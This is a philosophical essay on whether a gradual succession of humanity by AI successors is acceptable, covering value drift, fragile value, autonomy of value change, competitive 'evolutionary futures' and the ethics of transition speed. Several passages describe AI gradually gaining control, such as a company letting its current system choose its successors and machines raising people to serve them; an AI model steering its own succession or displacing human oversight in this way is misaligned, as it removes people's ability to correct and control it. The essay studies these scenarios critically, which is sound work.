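Falk Lieder, a reader of the review, thought the taste for sucralose was predictable after all, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and these also respond to good enough imitations. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, asked who could have predicted monasteries, chess or poetry. If Lieder is right, we could foresee some changes in values and guard against them, in machines and in ourselves. Grunewald's examples suggest that many other changes would still surprise us, though some may be welcome, as poetry is.

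### How far have values moved?

In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggested to Hanson that people's instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as wanting happiness, stays much the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Mowshowitz thought many ancient values were practical. In his view, people worshipped Apollo to get something in return and would happily stop if they learned it didn't work. Hanson replied that people rarely think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death as a means to anything.

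Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a change in values. A couple with two children may love children as much as their great-grandparents, who had nine, and have fewer only because they live in a city with good doctors and have no farm to work. In that case, their behaviour has changed without any change in values. By contrast, a father who no longer thinks he has the right to choose his daughter's husband has changed one of his values. A list of changed customs includes both kinds of case, so it tends to exaggerate how much values have changed.

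How far they will move in future depends on how the steps combine. Suppose each generation's values move by one unit. As with Aaronson's 1% changes, 100 steps in the same direction add up to 100 units, while 100 steps in random directions typically end about ten units from the start. To see why, we can square the sum of the steps:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)² = *n* + (the products of different steps)

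Each step squared is 1, so the squares add up to *n*. The products of different steps are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero. The average squared distance is therefore *n*, and the typical distance is the square root of *n*, which is 10 after 100 steps. Statisticians call this a random walk. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of notes from Duke University, gives the usual comparison with a drunkard who staggers left or right as he tries to go forward.

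In 2018 Hanson wrote that the historical trend in values looks like a random walk. If so, values would eventually drift any distance, but slowly. It would take 10,000 undirected steps to go as far as 100 steps in one direction. At one step per 25-year generation, that is 250,000 years instead of 2,500. But Hanson also says that competition drives the change, and competition tends to favour some directions over others. Even a slight preference adds up over many generations. The table includes a case in which 55 steps out of 100 go one way, and another in which the steps are random but human biology cancels a tenth of the accumulated distance each generation before the next step.

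| Steps | Random | Random, with biology pulling back | Slight selection (55 to 45) | Steady selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 14 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 2.3 | 45 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 1,005 | 10,000 |

After 25 generations, people could hardly tell from how far their values had changed whether anything was selecting them. After 10,000 generations, slight selection would have changed those values ten times as much as chance would have.

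Values that drift at random may never return to where they started. A random walk along a line or on a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about 34%, and it falls with each extra dimension. Values can vary in a great many ways at once, so we shouldn't rely on chance to bring them back.

The pull of biology makes the biggest difference. With it, random steps typically take people no more than 2.3 units from the start, however long they continue, and even steady selection of a full unit per generation would take them no further than 10 units. Nobody knows how strong the real pull is, though Hanson thinks it is weak. But if it exists at all, it undermines his fourth step, because AI successors might have nothing similar to hold their values near ours.

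Hanson also expects AIs to stay close to us, at least for a while, because companies will design them to fill jobs that people used to do, and because laws and social pressure will constrain them as they constrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly. A machine might do a nurse's job well without having anything like a nurse's values, and laws that protect people may not hold if machines have most of the power needed to enforce them.

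### If human drift is just as bad

Suppose Hanson is right that the values of unaltered humans would eventually drift so far that we would see nothing worthwhile in their world. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to influence human drift too. Similarly, a town that learns its harbour will silt up over the next few centuries might start dredging, but the news wouldn't make it sensible to let a company fill the harbour with rubble this year.

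Hanson's argument shows at most that we should treat the two futures alike, which we could do by worrying about both. He needs a further reason to accept them, and in conversation with Grace he gave two. He thought it neither feasible nor fair for us to choose what our descendants become, when we want to choose for ourselves. He also thought that making this choice for them would require too much sacrifice.

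To stop values drifting, people all over the world would have to agree on which changes to allow and enforce the agreement everywhere. Hanson thinks something like this has already happened with nuclear energy, and that we could have ten times as much energy if we hadn't turned away from it. The agreement would break down once colonists left for another star, because nobody could control what they became. So a civilisation determined to keep its values would have to stay at home, where he expects it would slowly decay. One that let its descendants go could fill the nearest million galaxies over the next billion years. He prefers the second option, even though those descendants will be very strange by our standards.

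The value of this prize depends on what the descendants are like. If their lives would be worthless by our standards, a million galaxies of them would be worth no more to us than one. Hanson's argument therefore works only if human drift is drastic enough to put our descendants on a par with AIs, but mild enough that their future is still worth having. That is possible, but if AIs drifted as mildly, we would have had less reason to fear them, and the comparison with human drift would add little to the argument.

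Grace asked whether we could delay change to get more control over future values. Hanson doubted that it would make a difference in the long run. But a thousand-year delay would use up only a millionth of the billion years he has in mind, so it would be a minor sacrifice if it gave people even a small chance of learning which changes to welcome. His better objection is that a world government able to impose such a delay might never agree to end it.

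Values may also stop drifting. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all human work, would make it possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or longer. If so, AGI could end the drift that Hanson's third premise projects into the future. It could also preserve the wrong values, as a machine programmed with the values of 1800 would have done.

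Hanson has become less relaxed about human drift. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that we have broken the cultural evolution that made humanity successful, and that the resulting drift could end our civilisation. He and Carlsmith agree that it matters how values change, but Hanson's remedy would be better selection, while Carlsmith wants people who care where values lead to have more influence over them.

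### One missing ingredient

So far we have assumed that twice as much change in values is always twice as bad, but Yudkowsky denies this. In passages Carlsmith quotes, he says that value is *fragile*, so changing just one of the things people care about could leave a future with almost no worth. Our successors might lose boredom, for example, and spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. Or they might keep everything about human flourishing except consciousness, leaving nobody to enjoy it.

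A simple model shows why this matters for gradual change. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, all at full strength, and every generation loses 1% of what remains of each. If the worth of a life is the average of the ingredients, half is left after 69 generations, as in Aaronson's example. But if the ingredients depend on one another, we should multiply them instead, and half is gone after about seven generations, or 170 years. If one ingredient disappears completely, the average falls by only a tenth, while the product falls to zero.

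The danger may also depend on how much power the successors have. Someone who judges restaurants by portion size will choose reasonably well in an ordinary town, because generous restaurants are often good in other ways. A machine that could design any restaurant and cared only about portion size would serve enormous portions with no regard for taste. Two sets of values that lead to nearly the same choices in familiar conditions can lead to very different choices when whoever holds them has enormous power. This is one version of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

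Scott Alexander compares moral theories to trains in the San Francisco area, which share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland and then separate. Someone who follows God's commands and someone who wants to maximise happiness can both give to charity and refuse to steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the first might build vast temples of precious stone and the second might fill the universe with drugged rats. In a gradual transition, a difference like this could go unnoticed for centuries if successors' values shifted slightly while their power was modest and they only later became able to remake the world.

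There are good reasons to doubt that value is this fragile. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual because they remove boredom or consciousness entirely. They don't show what happens when people's values change a little in an ordinary direction. Slightly less sugar may improve a cake, even though leaving out the flour would ruin it. Yudkowsky seems to be making a more general claim, that even a small random change to an exact description of happiness would quickly destroy what makes it worthwhile, but his examples do little to support it.

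Carlsmith adds that nobody has shown exactly when two similar sets of values will diverge. The argument from extreme power also depends on a single set of values reshaping everything, which checks and balances might prevent. If the differences between two kind and thoughtful people's values would not ruin the future for either of them, then small differences are not always disastrous, and studying why might show which differences between us and AIs are dangerous.

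The claim that value is fragile helps Hanson's opponents less than they might expect, because human drift would destroy fragile value too, and some AI successors might preserve value if it is robust. A generation that has to judge the next step would benefit more from knowing which few traits everything else depends on. A transition could then change many other traits with little risk, but even a small reduction in consciousness, or in the ability to care about other people, would be a reason to stop.

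### Would you have resisted?

Hanson contrasts argument with everything else that changes people's values. If argument is the only legitimate cause, then almost all our own values were shaped by illegitimate ones, and we can hardly complain if our successors' values are too.

The philosopher John Christman offers a better way to divide the causes. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins from the point that our values have to be in some sense our own, though nobody makes herself from nothing. Christman therefore looks at how a desire developed. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

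1. She didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A young woman may want to choose her own husband largely because factory wages have let people her age leave home. No argument persuaded her, but she probably wouldn't object if she understood the part that wages had played. A man may hate the people of a neighbouring country because a newspaper owner has printed invented atrocities to increase sales. He would probably object if he found out. Changing circumstances shaped both attitudes, but only hers passes Christman's test.

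The test therefore weakens the link between Hanson's second premise and his conclusion. Someone can accept much human change that argument did not cause, and still reject particular changes, in humans or through AI, that people would resist if they saw what was causing them. Christman says in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), that he hopes the test will also cover values and character traits, so it could apply to the larger changes that a succession would bring.

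Mele noticed that the third condition concerns only past reflection. Christman told him in correspondence that he would also require people to be minimally rational now. This addition matters for a long transition because a lineage could acquire its values blamelessly and later lose the ability to reconsider them.

Whether people resist a change also depends on the values they already have. A child has few values with which to judge her own upbringing. If machines raised a generation to want only to serve them, its members might study their upbringing carefully and find nothing wrong with it. The second condition would rule this out if the upbringing had dulled their ability to reflect, but not if they could reason well and had learned to approve of how they were raised.

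We might also doubt our values because of where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine how such arguments bear on AI. If natural selection gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, our holding them may be poor evidence that they are true. This doubt is a reason for people at the start of a transition to be modest about their values. But competition would give their successors no better evidence, so the doubt is not a reason to defer to those successors.

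### Three people who love jazz

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, applies similar questions to AI. The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes what she calls the *value change problem*. People's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and AI systems increasingly influence those values. She argues that designers should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

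Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he learns to enjoy it, like the student in Callard's music class. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever videos a website recommends, is recommended more and more about jazz, and within a few weeks is obsessed with it.

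There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so any objection must be to how someone came to love it. Ammann thinks it matters how far people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult tried to keep Elsa from doing so. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear. Nobody coerced Finley, but the website's owners chose the videos to make money, and such sites can become hard to stop using.

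Most people in a gradual succession would probably resemble Finley. Companies would offer them assistants, tutors and companions because these sold well, and people's values would change as an unplanned side effect. On Ammann's account, it would matter a great deal whether people could see this happening and do something about it. Being able to close one website isn't enough if every alternative works the same way.

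A reader objected that some good changes can't be stopped partway. Someone crossing a rope bridge, for example, may have to keep going because stopping in the middle would be dangerous. That seems right, and it suggests that people could agree to an irreversible change if they understood it beforehand. But the traveller can see the far side of the bridge, so the example may not apply to changes whose outcome people can't foresee.

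### A future nobody chose

Christman and Ammann ask what happens to a person's values, but a society's values can change without anyone changing their mind. If farmers have more children than foragers and take the foragers' land, after a few centuries nearly everyone will have farmers' values. Each of them may have acquired those values from loving parents and had no wish to resist. The change passes both tests because the people who would have objected left few descendants.

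Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. It produced more food from the same land, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Jared Diamond, like Hanson, thinks farming made individual lives worse at first, and he called it the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose.

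An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition, and many good things in the modern world came from competition. But Assadi describes two ways competition could have a lasting effect. If technology stops advancing, the most competitive way of life might stay dominant forever. Competition could also change what the competitors want, so that even if they later got control of their future, they would choose it using values that competition had given them. Digital minds that people could copy and modify for work might lose whatever didn't help them do their jobs, just as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might no longer be conscious.

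Assadi thinks three things could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that were advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors, as the foragers of the remote Andaman Islands did until ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

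*P*(no world government) × *P*(no coordination) × *P*(no defensive advantage),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. With 70% for each, which is an invented figure, the result is 34%. Assadi concludes that to be very confident that humanity will choose its future, one has to be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. This is less demanding than it may sound. Someone who gives each safeguard a 63% chance of appearing if the earlier ones fail would put the product at only about 5%. The assumption of inevitability is also open to question. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and they have survived, though this may be because wealth and rapid technological change have temporarily weakened the pressure on them.

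For Assadi, humanity would count as having chosen its future if some group of humans decided what goals to give the AGIs that would run the world. The group could be very small. Billions of other people might then have no more say than the foragers did, and their descendants might be unable to change anything. By Ammann's standard, this would prevent legitimate changes in values, and it could be worse than leaving the outcome to competition. We therefore need to know who chose and whether others could later correct them, as well as whether anyone chose at all.

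People can also control competition without ending it. In a passage that a reader posted beneath Hanson's review, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by deciding which of them reproduce, and Boudry thinks AI is domesticated in the same way, because designers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. A gradual transition could take AI from the dog's position to the cat's and beyond. A company might begin by choosing its next system itself, later ask its current system which one to choose, and eventually approve whatever the current system had built. Its managers would still sign off on every release, but people's wishes would have less and less influence on which systems survived.

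## Is a slow transition morally better than a fast one?

People need time to notice what is changing their values and do something about it. This is a reason to want a slow transition for what people can do with the time, which is different from thinking that slowness is good in itself. We can tell the two apart by comparing two transitions that differ only in speed.

Suppose two transitions consist of the same 80 steps and end with the same beings in charge of the same world. The slow one takes 2,000 years, with a step every 25 years, so someone who lives to 80 sees about three of them. The fast one takes 20 years, with a step every three months, and most people alive at the start see all 80. Neither involves killing or coercion, and people make the same mistakes in both and correct them equally well.

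Many of us would probably still prefer the slow one, perhaps because it keeps the human world going for longer. But the slow transition also finishes later, and we can have lateness without gradualness. People could change nothing for 1,980 years and then take all 80 steps in the last 20. If each step removes an eightieth of the human world, we can add up how much of it people would enjoy over the whole 2,000 years:

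| Schedule | Equivalent years of an unchanged human world |
|---|---|
| Fast, starting now | about 10 |
| Gradual | about 1,000 |
| Fast, starting late | about 1,990 |

Someone who thinks the human world is better than what replaces it should prefer the late transition, and someone who thinks it is worse should prefer the early one. Both should rank the gradual transition second. So wanting the human world to last is mainly a reason to start late, and we need other reasons to spread the steps out.

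### Time to notice mistakes

If an implant caused dementia after ten years, people in the slow transition would discover the problem before taking the next step, while people in the fast one would already have taken 40 more. This is a strong reason to go slowly, but it depends entirely on the effects of speed, so it disappears if we assume that people correct their mistakes equally well in both transitions.

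For waiting to help, people also have to learn something from it. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, imagines people in 1960 deciding to think about computers for 20 years before building any. He doubts they would have come up with much, because we often have to do things to learn about them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar assumption about AI that far exceeds human abilities. In his model, safety research goes at a moderate pace until researchers have a real system to study. It then goes very fast for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and eventually becomes very slow. A pause of a few months once researchers have that system could therefore achieve more than a delay of several years beforehand.

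He also suggests basing the decision on safety test results instead of a date fixed in advance. A transition could do the same by moving quickly through steps that are easy to test and pausing for a long time at the others. Some tests can't be hurried, though. If a new way of raising children made them unable to form friendships as adults, nobody could find out in three months.

Long gaps can also make mistakes harder to undo, since the people who knew the old way of doing things may have retired. A slow change can even hide a loss that people would notice in a fast one. English speakers have nearly always understood their parents, but hardly any of them today can read *Beowulf* without training. If the language had changed that much in 20 years, people would have noticed they could no longer talk to their grandparents, and they might have objected. Someone of 60 can compare the final state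 of the fast transition with the world she knew at 40, while people in the slow one have to rely on records.

### Time to adapt and to finish a life

Hanson thinks people can adapt to much faster change than we have now. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says the economy doubles roughly every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago and every 250,000 years some 20,000 years ago. He thinks we could still adapt if it doubled every year. He adds that the same rate of change was more disruptive a century ago because it was more visible, as people moved to cities and cars appeared, while most change now happens out of sight.

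If that is right, the kind of change may matter as much as its speed. But economies often adapt by leaving behind the people who can't. A 55-year-old weaver whose trade disappears in three months has to find other work. If it disappears over 25 years, the change is easier on him because he can retire without having to adapt, and his children can learn something else.

People train for careers, have children and move to be near their friends because they expect the world to stay recognisable for a few decades. A 20-year transition would wreck many of these plans even if it made everyone richer. People alive today can reasonably ask others to take that loss into account.

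This reason favours a slower transition only up to a point, because people alive today could finish their plans almost as well in a transition that took 200 years as in one that took 2,000. What counts as slow depends on how long people live. A woman with 1,400 years ahead of her, a figure Bostrom uses for life after a cure for ageing, would live through 56 steps of the 2,000-year transition.

She might also want more than to complete the plans she made at 30. Bostrom discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. He thinks people find this plausible because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness. But he cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If a faster transition could have made those patients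 well, a slower one that let them finish their lives in peace wouldn't obviously benefit them.

### Time to influence what comes next

Aaronson objected to an abrupt takeover partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. In our comparison, both transitions involve the same 80 decisions. In the fast one, the people who make the first decision are still there to make the last, and they can apply what they have learned and insist on what they originally wanted. In the slow one, people alive now take part in about three decisions, and their increasingly altered descendants make the other 77.

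So the slow transition allows more influence overall but leaves less of it to us. It would probably also spread influence more widely. Three months is hardly long enough for a public debate, let alone an election, so a few people in companies and governments would tend to make the decisions in a fast transition. This advantage of slowness is important, but it again comes from what people could do with the time, and a slow transition run by a hereditary committee wouldn't have it.

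The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slow change hasn't given people much influence in the past. Like Assadi, he gives the example of farming, which spread without anyone choosing it. He argues that as long as competition is strong, or values and customs drift largely at random, no generation really gets to choose the future.

For this reason, Garfinkel finds it unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make us lose control of our future. He suggests three clearer worries. Even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its direction. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Garfinkel notes that these people may have only slightly less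 control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but far less control over their own lives.

A slow transition gives people more time to coordinate, but they had thousands of years to coordinate about farming and didn't. It also doesn't ensure that people keep control of their own lives, since a state could take that control away as thoroughly over a century as over a decade.

### Attachment to what exists

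Conservatives offer a reason that seems closer to valuing slowness for its own sake. In "On Being Conservative" (1956), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described a disposition to enjoy what is present and familiar instead of looking for something better. People with this disposition find small, slow changes easier to bear than large, sudden ones. They think innovation is sure to bring some loss but may not bring any gain, and they like to see what one change has done before making another.

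The pauses are for catching mistakes, which we have already considered. But Oakeshott also thought that change deprives people of things they are used to, even when it improves their lives. He repeats a story about the Masai, who moved to a reserve in Kenya and gave its hills and rivers the names of those they had left behind. He thought people who have to undergo a great change use such devices to avoid "the shame of extinction". Our successors might likewise keep our festivals and place names. That could comfort the people living through the transition, but it wouldn't preserve whatever those names had stood for.

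The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have a reason to keep something valuable even if we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. One of his examples was a worn pencil eraser that he had used for decades and wouldn't have wanted to exchange, even for one that looked exactly the same. Samuel Scheffler makes the related point that it is hard to understand how someone could value things in general yet see no reason to preserve them.

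Cohen's argument is a good reply to Shiller, who would replace humanity with beings whose lives were better. If human life has value, we have some reason to keep it even if Shiller is right about the beings who would replace us. A large enough improvement can outweigh this reason, since Cohen didn't think conserving value was all that mattered. His argument also gives us no reason to keep the institutions of a slaveholding society, because they are unjust and he wanted to conserve only what is valuable.

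But Cohen's objection is to replacement, and a slow transition replaces as much as a fast one. His view would give us a reason to prefer the slow one only if something can survive a slow change that would destroy it if it happened quickly. A college is a plausible example. It remains the same college if it replaces its fellows one at a time over 40 years, but arguably not if it dismisses them all and hires strangers the next day.

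This is probably the best case for thinking that gradualness matters in itself. But the college survives because new fellows learn from the old ones, so the overlap matters more than the number of years. The fast transition could have just as much overlap, since most of the people who began it would still be there at the end. Overlap isn't enough either. If a college appointed slightly less scholarly fellows each year until none were scholars, it might keep its name and buildings but little else that Cohen would have wanted to conserve.

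### Whose clock?

When Hanson argued that human values would drift as far as AI values, some people answered that AI might change faster. Hanson replied that he was not sure why he should care about "clock time", as opposed to the rate at which the creatures that matter experience events.

He is right that years have no moral importance of their own. If everything ran 100 times faster, including our thoughts, pregnancies and aging, the 2,000-year transition would be over in 20 years and nobody would notice. But in a real fast transition, only machines would speed up. A child would still take 18 years to grow up, and 72 steps would pass in that time, so her parents wouldn't know what to prepare her for.

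Whether a transition is slow therefore depends on whose experience we use to measure it. A machine that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would experience the 20-year transition as 20,000 years. It would have plenty of time to adapt, but that would not help the parents.

Hanson's growth figures raise the same difficulty. Two doublings of the economy took 2,000 years at the old rate and take 30 at today's. Measured by economic growth, a 30-year transition now might therefore be as slow as a 2,000-year transition then. Measured in generations, it would be much faster, because a doubling used to take 40 generations and now takes less than one.

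Hanson has also connected speed with the discounting of distant events. Garfinkel quotes a passage in which Hanson concedes that faster change can make value drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. We can see why from the usual formula, which gives a loss that occurs after *T* years a weight of e^(−ρ*T*), where ρ is the yearly discount rate:

| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a loss after 20 years | Weight of a loss after 2,000 years |
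|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 14% |
| 1% | 82% | almost none |
| 50% | almost none | almost none |

Only people who discount the future moderately have much reason to prefer that the loss come later. Those who don't discount at all care equally about an early loss and a late one, and those who discount very steeply care about neither. Hanson adds that, when we are concerned for others, our discount rates should depend on the rate of change instead of calendar time. If we discounted by 1% per step of change, a loss after 80 steps would count for about 45% of its full weight, whether the steps took 20 years or 2,000.

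We would lose this reason to prefer the slow transition if we either discounted by the step or didn't discount at all. Not discounting seems more reasonable, since it is hard to see why a disaster should matter less just because it happens to people born later.

### What waiting costs

If the world at the end of a transition would be better than ours, every year of delay is a year without it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that this loss could be enormous, because advanced technology would let us settle much of the universe and support a vast number of happy lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. The universe will stay usable for billions of years, so whether we settle it at all matters much more than when we begin. He estimated that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

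On that reasoning, our slow transition would sacrifice very little. If the future lasts a billion years and a good future would be equally good throughout, the extra 1,980 years would be worthwhile as long as they reduced the chance of ruining everything by slightly more than two in a million.

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers the question from the standpoint of people who are already alive. Waiting is bad for them, he argues, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

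In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. An immediate launch raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability of disaster. This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years instead, the limit would be about 33%.

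A second model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of disaster if people launch now, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. The formula gives these delays:

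| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow research may achieve too little to justify waiting. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 1% of its current value each year, waiting a year reduces it by half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people die during that year. All of these delays are far shorter than 2,000 years.

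Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is more concerned that superintelligence might kill him before he reaches 65. One problem with the simple model is that it adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that we can read the probability of disaster as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch might kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The model would count this as an improvement, because it yields 4,200 years of life, compared with 4,000 without a launch.

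Bostrom's later models are more cautious. For example, each extra year counts for less the longer a life becomes, but most of the best delays he finds are still modest. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations. People may also want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as for their children to inherit a world they understand.

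His argument is also hard to apply to succession because the benefits he counts come mostly from better medicine, and people could in principle use a cure for ageing without handing over the world to whatever invented it. His models suggest a reason to get the cure first. If we knew that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he says, we might reasonably postpone the launch for 50 years, because that wait would cause no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. So if people could cure ageing separately, they could justify a much slower succession. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to slow it down would have to explain the delay to the people who would die during it.

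Delay also carries risks. Bostrom warns that a pause might shift development to less scrupulous countries or require oppressive government controls to enforce. In Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson similarly worries that the technology of a world that banned thinking machines would be hard to imagine without the totalitarian regime that enforced the ban.

A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if nobody procrastinated, each group of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and so might the group that replaced them. Each delay would be reasonable for the people who chose it, but together the delays could mean that nobody ever gets the benefits. Gradual succession can also go wrong through a series of small decisions, so decisions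 to wait need as much scrutiny as decisions to go ahead.

### Calls to slow AI development

People who want to slow AI development also have to say what the extra time is for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI. As Bostrom describes their position, the treaty would have no time limit, but they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to create a team of exceptionally intelligent people who could help the world through the transition safely.

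Bostrom prefers a much shorter delay than Yudkowsky and Soares do, and at a later stage. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards powerful AI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. For all three, the delay is a means to a safer result.

People can call for slower AI development without endorsing succession, whether slow or fast. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge permanently could support a slowdown, and so could someone who hopes to hand over the world to machines once they are safe. They would support different policies once the safety work was finished.

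## Do people accept gradually what they would reject at once?

Defenders and critics of gradual succession both tend to assume that people will put up with small changes. Defenders find this reassuring, while critics cite the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it cooks, though real frogs jump out. Psychologists have tested whether people accept gradually what they would reject at once, and the results are mixed.

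People can also come to accept something in different ways. Suppose a factory has been making a town's air worse for thirty years, and a man who lives there doesn't object. He may not have noticed, because no day was much worse than the one before. He may have noticed but lowered his standard, so that he now calls the air "clean" whenever he can see across the river. Or he may have learned that the factory pays for the hospital and decided that the bad air is worth it.

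He would give the same survey answer in each case, but he has accepted the bargain only if he thought about the hospital. If he hasn't noticed the change, he has no opinion about it. If his standard has moved, he approves of the air only because he now means something different by "clean".

### Pennies in a jar

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that comes closest to the frog story, though Bazerman no longer believes the result. Participants looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then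 on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

Four studies followed this pattern, with different rewards:

| Participants | What they earned money for | Approved inflated estimates after a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | approving | 52% | 24% |
| 74 | approving | 43% | 12% |
| 73 | approving | 56% | 32% |
| 75 | taking part (fixed fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 65 | judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

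The middle two rows come from one study of 148 people. Greed doesn't explain the difference well, since the gap remained when people earned nothing for approving. Even when they were paid, approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty, so it was worth about 6 cents on average.

Gino and Bazerman concluded that people had partly failed to notice the dishonesty. In the study of 148 people, those in the gradual groups decided faster, averaging 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4. When they later filled in word fragments such as "FR _ _ _", they produced fewer words like "fraud".

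But the groups differed in what they had learned as well as in how fast the estimates rose. The sudden group had seen ten accurate estimates, which taught them what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high, and nobody had corrected them. When participants in the second study made their own estimates afterwards, the gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the sudden group $10.23. So some people in the gradual group may have honestly changed their minds about the jar because they had seen bad evidence.

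Bazerman has since disowned the paper. In February 2025 he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. His account, *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on their joint work. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* had earlier presented evidence of fabricated data in other papers of hers. She denies fabricating anything, and that evidence did not concern the penny experiments. Even so, the failed replication and Bazerman's disavowal are reasons not to rely much on the result.

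### Slopes and cliffs

Experiments on people's own misconduct have had mixed results. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and his colleagues, reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe bribery if they could do it straight away than if they had first committed minor forms of corruption. Vice quotes the researchers as saying that the odds were 4.82 times higher. If 20% of the people in the gradual condition had offered a severe bribe, for example, that ratio would mean that about 55% of the others did.

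In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially in quick succession. If so, a series of small steps can offer some protection, because each step gives people another chance to feel guilty and refuse.

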